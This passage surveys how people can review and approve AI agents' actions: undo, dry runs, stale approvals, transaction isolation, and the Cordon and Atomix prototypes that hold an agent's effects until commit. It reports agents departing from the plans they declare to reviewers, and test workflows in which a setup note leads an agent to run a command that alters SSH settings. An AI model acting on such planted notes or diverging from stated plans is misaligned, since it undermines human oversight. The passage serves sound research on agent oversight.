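An approval should also cover the agent's fallbacks. Elmagarmid, Leu and colleagues observed that a task can often use more than one system for the same function, and Zhang and colleagues build on this idea. In their example, the traveller buys the non-refundable ticket and wants a rental car, but will take a limousine seat if no car is available. This alternative lets the trip go ahead when the preferred step fails after the pivot. However, a reviewer who approved the ticket and the car has not approved the limousine. In the billing task, the agent might credit the customer's account if the card is closed,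 and the reviewer should see that option before approving the refund.

### Reviewing after the fact

In *GOEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that people should often judge an agent's actions after they have run. Looking at the result is often much easier than working out beforehand what a piece of code or a request will do, because code is notoriously difficult to understand.

The GoEX system relies on two safeguards. One is undo, which the system may support by keeping earlier versions of files and databases, or by saving a copy of an email before the agent deletes it. The other is damage confinement, which limits the harm the agent can do to losses the user would accept. A user might risk a pizza going to the wrong address but deny the agent access to a bank account, or let it read email but not send it.

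The argument is persuasive for work such as reorganising a folder or redesigning a web page, where the result is much easier to judge than the instructions that produce it. But the agent can often do such work on a copy, so the reviewer can see the same result before it affects anyone else. Acting first is more useful when no realistic copy exists, for instance with another company's service, although that is usually where the user has the least power to undo anything. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that undo depends on the level of access, and that running actions before checking them could be a "non-starter in many applications".

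Undo also cannot reverse a disclosure. In the running example of *GOEX*, a user asks an assistant to email their boss, and the assistant sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. *GOEX* gives deleting a Slack message as an example of undo. Deletion removes the text from the channel, but people who have read it still know what it said.

For effects that cannot be undone, GoEX falls back on damage confinement, in which the user decides in advance what the agent may do. For example, a user might let an agent read email but not send it. This protects the user, but it also blocks useful emails that a reviewer could have approved one by one.

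Late review also leaves more to undo. Patil and colleagues point out that feedback on an agent's actions may arrive slowly, and that more work may build on a mistake in the meantime.

### What outsiders have already seen

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built undo into a server that receives and stores email, so that administrators could recover from mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. Restoring a backup would lose all the mail that had arrived since the backup was made. Their system instead rewinds the whole server to a time before the mistake, lets the administrator repair the fault, and then replays everything that users and incoming mail did in the meantime. It can replay these actions because it records what each user meant to do, such as deleting a particular message, and not just the effect on the disk.

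An agent's mistakes could need the same treatment. Restoring the billing database to its state before the agent started would also erase a day's work by the staff, but a replay could recover that work.

Users may already have seen the faulty version. After a repair to the spam filter, for example, a message that a user has read might disappear from the inbox. The system records what it originally showed each user and compares that record with the result of the replay. A correction needs no explanation if nobody saw the old version, but otherwise the system usually puts a message in the user's mailbox that apologises and explains the change. Brown and Patterson believe that users will accept this because users already accept virus filters that replace a dangerous message with a notice.

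People also act on what they have seen. A user might delete a message because of its text, and the replay might then change that text. The system can't tell whether the user would still want the message deleted, so it cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide.

Brown and Patterson's handling of bounces, the notices that a message could not be delivered, is especially relevant to approvals. If a configuration error makes the server reject a message and the sender receives a final bounce, the sender may phone the recipient or write to someone else instead. The undo system therefore must not deliver the original message during a later replay. To leave time for repairs, the server typically holds the final bounce for four hours. Meanwhile, it notifies the sender that delivery has failed but will be retried.

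A company could use both techniques with an agent. If it logged who had read each changed row, it could respond to a late refusal by quietly restoring the unread rows and listing the people who need an explanation. Holding the billing emails for four hours after the refunds would let a reviewer correct the wording, though customers might already have seen the money arrive. Neither technique can take information back from someone who already has it. Brown and Patterson's server manages the mail it receives and doesn't try to retrieve messages from other people's servers.

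### Measuring reversibility

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, study users who change their instructions while an agent is working. A reviewer who objects halfway through a task creates much the same problem. They sort actions into four classes and ask what happens if an action conflicts with the new instructions:

| Class | Their example | Cost when the user changes course |
|---|---|---|
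| Idempotent (changes nothing outside the agent) | Reading a file | None |
| Reversible | Creating a file | Usually small |
| Compensable | Booking a ticket that has a cancellation fee | Always some cost |
| Irreversible | A settled payment | The agent can't fully meet the new instructions |

These results follow directly from the definitions. In practice, they mean that a better model can't remove the losses in the last two rows once the agent has acted. The remedy is to change the tools, for example by adding a cancellation function, or to move irreversible steps to the end.

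Zhai and colleagues summarise a task's flexibility in a reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. Suppose the billing agent has four tools, which read the table, change a row, issue a refund and send an email. The first two qualify, so the ratio is 0.5. If the company adds ten read-only tools, the ratio rises to 12/14, or about 0.86, although the agent still issues 40 refunds and sends 40 emails.

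The ratio is therefore a poor guide to how much review a task needs. Zhai and colleagues use it to derive a minimum for the expected number of costly actions, which is one minus the ratio, multiplied by the number of actions. This minimum holds only if costly tools make up at least as large a share of the agent's calls as of its toolbox. An agent with one tool for reading and one for sending email has a ratio of 0.5, so the formula gives a minimum of 500 costly actions in 1,000. If the agent reads 999 records and sends one email, it takes only one costly action. Computing the ratio from calls instead of tools would help. In the billing task, it would be about 0.34, because one read and 40 row changes make up 41 of the 121 calls. But the ratio still wouldn't reflect how much harm each call could do, so sending a medical record to the wrong person would count the same as sending a thank-you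 note.

Classifying an action also takes judgement. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction. That makes sense if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it leaked a secret.

Their advice on how far to go back is more useful to a reviewer. The agent should return to the point just before the earliest conflicting action that it can't reverse exactly, and keep the work before that. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, this discarded an average of 0.78 completed actions per run, compared with 11.41 for undoing everything and starting again. A reviewer can therefore object to one step without necessarily losing all the completed work. The results were about equally good, scoring 3.07 with partial rollback and 3.17 with a full restart on a five-point scale. Agents that had the revised instructions from the start scored 3.79, so deciding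 early was still better than either kind of repair.

### How many steps to allow between reviews

The pivot rule does not determine how often to review a long stretch of reversible work. A simple model, which comes from none of the works above, shows the trade-off. Suppose that a person reviews the agent's work after every k steps, and that:

- each review costs c minutes, however many steps it covers;
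- each step has a probability p of being wrong;
- one error means undoing and repeating the whole segment, at a cost of r minutes per step.

If pk is small, the chance of an error somewhere in the segment is about pk, and repeating the segment costs rk. The expected cost of a segment is then c + rpk², so the cost per step is:

c/k + rpk

Longer segments spread the time for a review over more steps but put more work at risk. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives k = √(c/(rp)). With c = 5 minutes, r = 1 minute and p = 1%, the best length is √500, or about 22 steps.

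The last column of the table drops the approximation. It also allows for errors in the repeated work, so each new attempt needs its own review until one is correct.

| Steps between reviews | Minutes per step, simple formula | Minutes per step, repeating until correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.01 | 5.06 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 22 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 120 | 1.24 | 2.48 |

Reviewing every step takes about ten times as much work as reviewing every 22 steps. Small changes in segment length around the optimum make little difference, so a rough estimate of the error rate p is enough. The optimal length is inversely proportional to the square root of p, so if an agent makes one hundredth as many errors, its segments should be only ten times as long, or about 224 steps.

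The simple formula fails for long segments. At 120 steps, pk is 1.2, which can't be a probability, and the formula gives only half the value in the last column. The more careful calculation gives a best length of 20 steps, compared with 22 from the simple formula, so the approximation is reasonably accurate near the optimum.

The model also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer catches only half of them, regardless of segment length, the formula gives segments of about 32 steps, because fewer detected errors mean less repeated work. This is a bad reason to review less often, since the model ignores the harm from missed errors. Including that harm can make shorter segments better. Suppose that each missed error loses ten hours of work, and that the share of errors missed rises by half a percentage point with every step in the segment, reaching 10% at 20 steps. The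 best length then falls to about 11 steps. The real relationship between segment length and missed errors depends on how people review long lists, which experiments would need to measure.

Short segments can also hide errors, because they split up a list that the reviewer needs to see as a whole. In the billing task, 22 steps cover the row, refund and email for only about seven of the 40 customers.

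Finally, the model assumes that the company can undo everything in a segment. This assumption fails if refunds go out before the review, and shorter segments may not help. Suppose each of the 40 refunds has a 1% chance of being wrong, and each mistake loses 100 euros. The expected loss is 40 euros whether the reviewer checks after every refund or once at the end, because the money has already gone out by the time of either check. The formula can therefore set the time between reviews only for work that the company can still undo, and every pivot needs approval before it runs.

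## Theory: dry runs, snapshots and approvals that go stale

Before approving a refund, a reviewer needs to see what it would do. A dry run can show this, but what it leaves out depends on how the software produces the preview. The preview also goes out of date, because colleagues, customers and other agents keep changing the data while the reviewer reads.

### What each kind of dry run leaves out

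The simplest preview is the agent's own description of its plan. In the billing task, the agent might write that it will correct 40 rows, refund the difference and email the customers. This tells the reviewer what the agent intends, but the agent can still act differently. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared stated plans with logs of the actual work in 2,646 sessions with coding agents. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their stated steps. The median plan had about six steps, while the median log had 59 actions. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code after it strayed from its plan, so straying was not a sign of bad work. But a reviewer who saw only the plan would have approved some steps the agent never took, without seeing many of its actual actions.

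Agents often depart from the plans they declare, especially long ones. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, checked whether agents carried out their declared steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. Agents did so in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On one set of web-browsing tasks, Qwen3.6 followed 62% of its shortest plans but only 4% of those with more than ten steps. The paper's remedy is a separate program that controls execution and enforces the declared structure.

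Terraform, a tool for managing cloud servers and networks, computes its preview instead. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program reads the current state of the servers, compares it with the user's configuration, and lists the changes that would make the two match. A similar plan for the billing task would list 40 old and new balances and 40 refund amounts, so the reviewer would not depend on the agent's description of them. Terraform marks values that do not exist yet as "known after apply".

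A computed plan covers only the changes that the tool would request. It may not show that the cloud provider will refuse a new server because the account has reached its limit. In a database, it would miss the effects of triggers, code that the database runs automatically when a row changes. For example, a trigger on the billing table might lift the block on a customer's orders as soon as the debt falls. An agent can also narrow the preview with Terraform options that skip reading the current state or plan for selected objects only. HashiCorp warns that skipping the read can produce an incomplete or incorrect plan, so the reviewer needs to know which options the agent used.

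Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, can check a request on its server without saving the result. According to Kubernetes (2019), an earlier kind of dry run ran entirely on the user's computer, so it missed the server's validation rules, its default values and any changes made by webhooks, which are outside programs the server calls before accepting a request. With `--dry-run=server`, the request goes through every normal stage except the final save, and the server returns the object it would have stored. Some generated values, such as names and network addresses, may differ in the real run.

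Some of the checks made during a dry run can have side effects, such as changing the count of quota in use. Under the design in Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the server rejects a dry run that would call a webhook without dry-run support. This is inconvenient, but better than letting a preview have real effects.

The server-side check has two further limits. Since the server saves nothing, it cannot preview a step that depends on an earlier one. If a billing service worked this way, an agent could preview creating a customer record but not attaching a refund to it, because the record would not exist yet. Kubernetes also requires the same permission for a dry run as for the real request, so an agent that can preview a deletion can also carry it out, unless a separate program holds the permission and runs previews for the agent.

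Running the whole task on a copy of the database, or on a branch that shares unchanged data with the original, closes several of these gaps. Triggers fire, later steps build on earlier ones, and the reviewer can compare the data before and after. However, the copy does not include the payment provider, and a stand-in may accept all 40 refunds when the real provider would reject one because the card is closed and delay others because the agent has exceeded its rate limit, the number of requests it may send in a given time. Someone also has to disconnect the copy from outside systems, because if a trigger can still send email, customers will receive messages about refunds that nobody has approved.

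None of these methods shows how people will react. A language model can try to predict their reactions, such as some customers phoning to ask about unexpected money, and how the provider will respond. Predictions therefore cover the widest range of effects, but they have the weakest basis. A model cannot account for a trigger that nobody has described to it, and a wrong prediction may be as convincing as a right one. Experiments are needed to measure how often such predictions come true.

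### A finished result that nobody else can see

After the agent works on a copy, someone still has to bring the result back into the live data. Snapshot isolation handles this within a single database. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) defines it with two timestamps. The first marks the start of the transaction and fixes the data it reads. The transaction also sees its own changes, which stay private until it commits.

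The transaction gets the second timestamp when it is ready to commit. The transaction must abort if another transaction changed any of the same items and committed between the two timestamps. This rule, called first-committer-wins, prevents a transaction from overwriting a change that was not in its snapshot.

The arrangement suits review well. Suppose the agent starts at 10:00 and has changed its 40 rows by 10:30. The approval software can query the finished result from inside the transaction, add up the corrections and look for customers who appear twice. Meanwhile, everyone else can read the old balances without waiting.

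In practice, a database may combine snapshots with locks. *Serializable Snapshot Isolation in PostgreSQL* (2012) mentions the write locks a transaction takes when it updates a row. A long review would therefore still block other changes to the 40 rows, as it does under two-phase commit.

An older design, from Kung and Robinson's *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (1981), avoids these locks by dividing a transaction into three phases. In the read phase, the transaction reads freely but writes only to private copies. In the validation phase, the system checks for conflicts with transactions that have finished in the meantime. If there are none, the write phase makes the private copies public. The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes that conflicts are rare.

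As Kung and Robinson point out, all the intended changes are known by the end of the read phase. That makes it a natural point for approval. The reviewer should decide before validation because, in the simplest version of the design, validation and writing form a single step that no other commit can interrupt. If the reviewer decided between the two, either every other commit would have to wait or the validation result could go out of date.

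When validation fails, the transaction starts again. For an agent, this may mean another half hour of work and a new list for the reviewer to read. Berenson and colleagues doubted that snapshot isolation suits long updates that compete with many short ones, because a long transaction is unlikely to be the first to write everything it changes. An agent's task is very long by database standards when it has to wait for a person.

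Kung and Robinson's remedy for a transaction that fails repeatedly is to lock the whole database while it runs to completion. This is tolerable if the transaction takes a fraction of a second, but not if it has to wait for a reviewer. The system also keeps only a limited number of past changes to check against, so a transaction that started too long ago fails validation even if nothing conflicts with it. This could happen to a transaction that waits overnight for approval.

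### Two sound approvals that overspend a reserve

First-committer-wins detects a conflict only when two transactions write the same item, so it can miss a conflict between two approvals. Suppose a company sets aside 10,000 euros for refunds and records each refund in its own row. At 10:00, two agents handling separate complaints each read the table and find the whole reserve unused. Each proposes a refund of 6,000 euros, and a different reviewer approves each proposal, seeing that 4,000 euros would remain. The agents then write their refunds in different rows, so the database finds no conflict. Both transactions commit, and the company pays out 12,000 euros.

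Both reviewers judged correctly from what they saw, and more detail about either refund would not have helped them. Berenson and colleagues call this anomaly write skew. Their example is a bank that lets one of several jointly held accounts go negative as long as the combined balance does not. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) gives the pattern in its simplest form, where one transaction reads x and writes y while the other reads y and writes x.

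Serialisable isolation rules this out by requiring the result to match some order in which the transactions ran one at a time. In either order, the second agent would have found only 4,000 euros left, so the database cannot let both commit. It can enforce this by locking what each transaction reads or, as in Kung and Robinson's validation, by checking at commit whether anything the transaction read has changed. With validation, the first agent's refund changes the total that the second agent relied on, so the second transaction fails. The refund that commits first goes ahead, even if the other customer has the better claim.

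Some databases do not offer serialisable isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), which describes an Amazon database, explains that customers can design their tables so that conflicting transactions must write to the same item. For the reserve, this could be a single row holding the unused amount, which every refund must reduce. First-committer-wins would then catch the second refund. Customers can also use `FOR UPDATE`, which reads a row and claims it as if the transaction were about to change it.

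None of these methods works if the check and the refund belong to separate transactions, which may happen when an agent reads the reserve with one tool call and issues the refund with another. In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng (2026) attempted 256 transfers against a shared budget with room for 50. About 80 went through when the software checked the budget and made each transfer without coordinating the two steps, compared with exactly 50 when it protected both steps together.

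The same applies to any data the reviewer relies on. If the reviewer looks up the reserve on a separate dashboard, the agent's transaction has no record of that read and cannot check it at commit.

### How quickly an approval goes stale

A simple model shows how much the waiting time matters. Suppose that conflicting changes arrive independently at an average rate of L per hour. The chance that none arrives within t hours is exp(−Lt), so the chance that the approval is out of date is:

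1 − exp(−Lt)

The table uses three rates. The highest is from the earlier billing example, where a request to change one of the agent's 40 rows arrives every 50 seconds.

| Time since the agent read the data | One change every 5 hours | 2 changes an hour | 72 changes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.3% | 3% | 70% |
| 5 minutes | 2% | 15% | 99.8% |
| 30 minutes | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
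| 14 hours | 94% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The data can go stale from the moment the agent reads it, not just from when the reviewer receives the request. If the agent works for 25 minutes and the reviewer takes five to answer, the data has had 30 minutes to change. At two changes an hour, the chance of a stale approval is then 63%, even though the reviewer was quick.

Asking again after every conflict works only if Lt, the expected number of conflicting changes during one attempt, is small. If each attempt takes the same time, the average number of attempts until one succeeds is exp(Lt). At two conflicting changes an hour, this average is about 2.7 if each attempt takes 30 minutes, but about 55 if each takes two hours.

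Smaller transactions let far more of the approved changes commit. In the billing example, each row has a 74% chance of being unchanged after ten minutes, but the chance that all 40 are unchanged is about 1 in 160,000, so a single transaction for all of them would almost never commit. If every customer has a separate transaction, about 30 of the 40 can go ahead, and the reviewer needs to recheck only the other ten.

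The rate also depends on what counts as a conflict. Serialisable isolation has to consider changes to data that the agent only read, and an agent may read far more than it writes. *Aurora DSQL* uses snapshot isolation partly because it aborts fewer transactions. For approvals, L should ideally include only changes that could alter the reviewer's decision, but a database cannot identify those changes. Real changes also come in bursts, so a rate averaged over a day will understate the risk during office hours.

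### Rechecking before the action runs

One remedy is to lock the data during the review, but this creates the same queues as two-phase commit. Another is to let other work continue, check whether the data has changed when the approval arrives, and ask the reviewer again if it has.

The check has to include the version of the data being changed. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026) reports a test in which one agent session read a protected file and queued a change to it for approval. A second session then obtained approval for its own change and saved a newer version. When the first session's change was approved, the software checked who had requested it, the file, the kind of operation, and whether permissions had changed. It did not check the file's version, so it overwrote the newer one. The test was run only once, but nothing in the software's design would have prevented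 the error.

Comparing the versions and writing the change must be a single indivisible operation, because otherwise another change can arrive between the two steps. In Kubernetes, a request to replace an object includes the version the client last read, and the server rejects the request if the object has changed since.

Terraform applies the same idea to a whole plan. It records the infrastructure it manages in a file called the state. Each new version has a higher serial number, and all versions in a series share an identifier called the lineage. *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that a saved plan contains both values. When a user tells Terraform to apply the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and stops unless both values match. The user's approval therefore applies only to one list of changes and one version of the state.

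HashiCorp's hosted service is stricter. According to HashiCorp's *Run modes and options*, a saved plan never runs without confirmation, even if the user has enabled automatic approval for ordinary runs. If the state changes before the user confirms, the service discards the plan.

Terraform's check is rather coarse. One serial number covers the whole state, so a change to any server invalidates saved plans for all the others. *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, another forum thread, notes that even a command that edits only Terraform's own records can make a plan stale. The check can also miss real changes. If a colleague alters a server through the cloud provider's website, the serial number stays the same until Terraform updates its state, so an outdated plan can still pass.

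Terraform also has no direct way to show what has changed since the user saved the plan. The forum's suggestion is to make a new plan and compare its text with the old one. An approval system for agents should do this automatically. A reviewer who receives the same list of 40 customers twice may read it less carefully the second time, but with a note that three balances have changed, they know where to look.

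### Approving a condition or reserving an amount

Reviewers can avoid some repeat requests by approving a change together with a condition. For example, a reviewer might approve a refund of 90 euros if the customer's balance still includes the March overcharge and nobody has refunded it yet. The approval stays valid if the customer changes address or pays for something else. Kubernetes supports a simple version, in which a request can include tests and the server makes the change only if they pass.

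In the reserve example, each reviewer could approve a 6,000-euro refund on the condition that at least that much of the reserve remains unused. The first refund would go ahead, and the second would fail without the software asking anyone again. The software must check the condition and record the refund in the same serialisable transaction, or both checks could pass on the same 10,000 euros.

However, the reviewer has to anticipate what might change. The condition on the 90-euro refund does not cover a customer who has since disputed the original charge with their bank. Broader conditions also leave more of the decision to software. An instruction to refund "whatever the overcharge is" would pay 900 euros if someone had mistyped 90 as 900, although a cap would reduce the loss.

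A reservation protects only the resource that the approval depends on. While the first reviewer considers a refund of 6,000 euros, the system sets that amount aside, and other agents can use the remaining 4,000. Peng compared reservations with locking and rechecking in a test with one transfer awaiting approval, one competing for the same budget, and 16 unrelated transfers. The test simulated the review with a delay of about one second.

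| Method | Unrelated transfers completed during the wait | Competing transfer | Approved transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock everything | 0 of 16 | Waits | Goes ahead |
| Recheck after approval | 16 of 16 | Goes ahead | Fails |
| Lock only the shared budget | 16 of 16 | Waits about a second, then fails | Goes ahead |
| Reserve the amount | 16 of 16 | Fails at once | Goes ahead |

The test guaranteed a conflict, so it does not measure how often rechecking would fail in normal use. The methods that protected approvals also slowed down under heavy load. In a larger test with 64 teams, only 12.4% of unrelated transfers finished within the one-second wait when the system used reservations, and 7.5% when it locked the budgets. Peng attributes this to overhead in the prototype. If the reviewer eventually refuses, other agents may have had to turn down valid refunds while the reservation was held.

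Peng outlines how reservations might work with outside services such as a payment provider, but did not test them. The company would reserve the 6,000 euros in its own database before contacting the provider, and attach an idempotency key to the refund request. If the refund succeeded, the database would mark the money as spent, and if it failed, the money would return to the reserve. If the connection dropped before the provider answered, the money would stay set aside until the company found out whether the refund had gone through.

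## Experiments: holding an agent's actions until commit

The theory supports having an agent work where nobody else can see its changes and holding its outgoing actions until a person approves them. Two 2026 prototypes, Cordon and Atomix, do much of this for working agents. Each sits between the agent and its tools, and their developers tested them on tasks in which something goes wrong.

### Cordon's shadow copy and outbox

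Cordon, built by Chen and colleagues, treats a whole task as one transaction. When the agent writes or deletes a file, the change goes into a shadow copy instead of the real folder. When the agent runs a command, Cordon copies the working folder to a temporary location, adds the agent's earlier changes and runs the command there, without network access by default. The agent's later reads use the shadow copy, so the agent sees its own edits while everyone else sees the old files.

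A shadow copy can't contain a message or a request to another service, so Cordon puts these in an outbox. Each entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results the content is based on, any authorisation, and an idempotency key.

A task goes through three phases. In the example of the agent that investigates an outage, using logs that contain a secret access key, they work like this:

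1. Prepare: The agent reads the logs, and Cordon marks the result as containing a secret. The agent then summarises the failures, and Cordon records that the summary came from the logs. The agent's note on how to fix the problem goes into the shadow copy, and its Slack message goes into the outbox.
2. Validate: Cordon checks the whole task against its rules. One rule forbids any path from a secret to a destination that isn't authorised to receive it. If the Slack channel has no such authorisation, the path from the logs to the summary to the message breaks the rule.
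3. Commit or abort: If the task passes, Cordon moves the changed files into the real folder and releases the approved messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the files and cancels the messages. If the rules call for a person's approval, the message stays in the outbox until the answer arrives.

The rule tracks a text's source rather than its wording, so it catches a key that has been paraphrased or encoded. It could also stop a harmless message, because a summary of the logs counts as derived from the secret even if the key doesn't appear in it. Someone would then have to read the message and decide whether to send it.

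Before it commits, Cordon lists the staged files, deletions and outgoing actions, and it moves the files into place only if they still match the list. This helps ensure that what runs is what the reviewer approved. However, the prototype's shadow copy covers files, and the 40 billing rows would probably sit on a database server. The company would have to hold those changes another way, such as in a list of pending work.

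After a crash, Cordon aborts any task that had not started to execute. If a command had run partway, Cordon requires manual review because it can't determine how far the command got. It doesn't resend a message that may already have gone out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

### Forty-five risky tasks

Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that lead an agent into a harmful action. The workflows cover six fields, including coding, customer support and office work, and five kinds of harm, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files at once. In one workflow, the agent reads a setup note and runs a routine-looking helper command. The command adds data to the computer's settings for SSH, a system for remote logins. The agent's request includes nothing about those settings. Cordon runs the command on the shadow copy, detects the changed file and blocks the change.

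Without Cordon, the harmful effect occurred in all 45 cases. Adapters modelled on existing defences, such as prompt filters, output scanners and sandboxes (isolated environments for running commands), stopped 14 cases, missed 26 and detected 5 only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45.

This result shows that Cordon works on the problems its designers had in mind. The same team wrote the cases, Cordon's rules and the stand-ins for competing defences, and the five kinds of harm correspond closely to the rules. Cases written by another team might well produce a lower score. The workflows were also short, averaging fewer than four model calls each with Cordon off (162 in total).

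The team timed the same 45 workflows under different approval settings:

| Setting | Mean task time | Model calls, all tasks | Approval requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Cordon | 25.55 s | 162 | 0 |
| Approve every request | 31.35 s | 119 | 45 |
| Reject risky requests | 23.64 s | 125 | 36 |
| Mixed | 31.12 s | 127 | 40 |

Software gave these approvals and rejections according to the setting. A reviewer who approved everything would presumably release the harmful effects too, but the paper reports only how long the approve-everything runs took, not how many harmful effects they released.

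The times include an "approval wait", which the paper never defines. Excluding this wait, tasks took about 18 to 19 seconds each with Cordon, 24.6% to 27.9% less than without it. The wait must therefore account for 12 or 13 of the 31.35 seconds in the approve-everything runs. Since the study describes no human reviewers, this figure probably reflects the test set-up rather than the time a person needs to read a request. If a person took ten minutes, Cordon's four or so seconds of bookkeeping would hardly matter.

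The drop in model calls may not carry over to ordinary work either, because much of it came from stopping harmful runs early, and harmless tasks have to run to the end.

In 15 trials of five scripted failures, Cordon discarded the agent's changes in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, left no differences behind, and allowed the task to continue every time. The ordinary restore and reset commands in Git, the standard program for tracking versions of files, left a median of 73 differences because they ignore files that Git isn't tracking, and the task could not continue in any trial. A Git reset followed by a clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the agent had changed file permissions. A reviewer who rejects an agent's changes to local files in Cordon therefore loses the agent's work but doesn't have to clean up after it.

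Cordon also didn't visibly hurt the agent's performance on ordinary tasks. On a sample from τ-bench, which simulates customer service, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without. On a sample from Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks for the command line, it scored 100% both ways. A company would want to know how often Cordon will interrupt people over harmless work, but the paper doesn't report how many approvals it requested during these tasks.

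A later system, EffectMatch, checks more directly that the result matches the approval. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it collects the lasting changes from a run and compares them with what the application approved before letting them commit, so it could catch a database update that also creates a notification nobody approved. On 206 business tasks, it let every correct run through and prevented every incorrect commit tested. As with Cordon, the experiment took the approval as given and did not examine how a person would reach it.

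### Atomix: effect classes, sealing and frontiers

Atomix holds back fewer effects than Cordon does. It lets reversible effects, such as database writes and refundable bookings, happen immediately, and holds irreversible ones, such as emails and money transfers, until commit. It also holds a third class, bufferable effects, which includes changes to data in memory.

In the billing task, the 40 row changes would therefore go live before any review. The refunds would too, if whoever wrote the adapter had classed them with refundable bookings. To hold all of these actions for review, the company would need adapters that stage the row changes and class the refunds as irreversible.

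Once all the agent's calls have returned, the software that runs the agent seals the transaction. If the agent tries to add anything after that, Atomix aborts the transaction. A sealed transaction is therefore good to show a reviewer, because nothing can be added to it during the review.

Atomix then has to settle the order of transactions that touch the same data. Each transaction has a number, and each resource, such as a customer's order, has a counter called a frontier. A transaction numbered e can commit only if:

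frontier(r) ≥ e for every resource r that it read or changed

The frontier of a resource may reach e only after every transaction numbered below e that touches the resource has committed or aborted. Suppose transaction 5 cancels order 17 while transaction 6 changes its delivery address. Transaction 6 must wait for transaction 5. If transaction 5 commits, the order is no longer what transaction 6 read, so Atomix aborts transaction 6 and retries it on the new data. Transaction 7, which concerns only order 18, doesn't wait for either.

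This requires the software that runs the agent to advance the frontiers correctly. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately advanced one too early, all 200 test transactions committed out of order.

The last step before release is the pre-commit hook, where developers can add their own check. Atomix itself doesn't check whether a transaction makes sense. In one test, it committed all 22 invalid transactions without a hook and none with a hook that checked them. That check was a program, but the hook could instead show the sealed transaction to a reviewer and wait for an answer.

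A slow reviewer would hold up other work. While a transaction is in the hook, the frontiers of its resources can't move past it, so later transactions on the same resources have to wait. This keeps other agents' work from making the approval stale, but it creates the same kind of queue as a lock, even for data the transaction only read. Atomix also can't detect changes that bypass it, such as a colleague's direct edit to the database, so these can still make an approval stale.

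### Which methods held back the email

Mohammadi and colleagues tested Atomix on a workflow that includes an email and then has to abort, so the email should not go out. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes of failure. In one case, the agent explores several plans at once and discards all but one. In another, the pre-commit hook vetoes the transaction.

They built simplified versions of other methods for comparison. Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state after a failure and runs the steps again. The table shows how many emails went out that should not have:

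| Method | Tool failure | Discarded plan | Stale read | Veto | Timeout | Total of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Try-Confirm/Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Locks, log and rollback | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| Atomix, email in the wrong class | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| Saga compensation | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 400 |
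| No transactions | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |

Every method also delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the email should have been sent, so none of them reached zero by blocking everything.

Each cell is either 0 or 100, so the 500 trials amount to five situations, and the totals depend on which situations the team chose. The veto is the situation closest to a human refusal, and only the agent without transactions sent the email in that case. Atomix held the email back even when it was in the wrong class. The paper doesn't explain why, but the veto may have come before the workflow reached the email. The experiment is strong evidence for holding emails back when software fails, but it doesn't show that Atomix handles a refusal better than the simpler methods.

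Two of those methods also leaked nothing once the team had adapted them to the email tool. Atomix needed less code, with 17 lines per tool compared with about 50 for Try-Confirm/Cancel and 30 for locks with a log. In a separate test, the team set up Try-Confirm/Cancel only for the database, and the emails from every discarded plan still went out. A company with two or three risky tools might do just as well with a simple outbox for each.

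### Finishing the task when tools fail

Another set of tests measured whether an agent could finish its work when tool calls failed at random. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, handled shop orders from τ-bench. A run counted as a clean success only if it completed the task without leftover changes, duplicates or failed compensations.

With a 30% chance of a fault on every call, Atomix achieved clean success in 57% of runs, checkpoint replay in 53%, and the other six methods in 0% to 7%. The top two differed by one task out of 30. In a larger comparison with fewer faults, Atomix scored 58.8% and checkpoint replay 53.5% over 114 runs, a difference that could still be due to chance. Checkpoint replay is therefore about as good as Atomix at finishing tasks, but it repeats actions such as sending emails when it replays the steps.

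Atomix's large lead over the other methods depends partly on the kind of fault and the task. When faults came in bursts of three, at an average rate of about 12%, the agent without transactions reached 60%, compared with 67% for Atomix. On web-browsing tasks with a 30% fault rate, locks with a log reached 48%, compared with 57% for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues chose the fault rates to stress the methods and don't present them as typical of real tools.

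In both the Cordon and Atomix studies, a program issued every approval, rejection and veto. The experiments therefore show only that software can hold an action and then carry out the answer it receives. They did not test human judgement. Cordon's record of where a message came from could be very useful to a reviewer, but nobody in the study had to make a decision using that record.

### Labels that somebody has to write

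Both systems rely on people to describe what each tool does. In 200 trials with the wrong effect class, Atomix released 17 irreversible effects. In another 200, the adapters named too few of the resources a call touched, and 66 conflicts got through. Naming too many resources was safe but made transactions wait unnecessarily.

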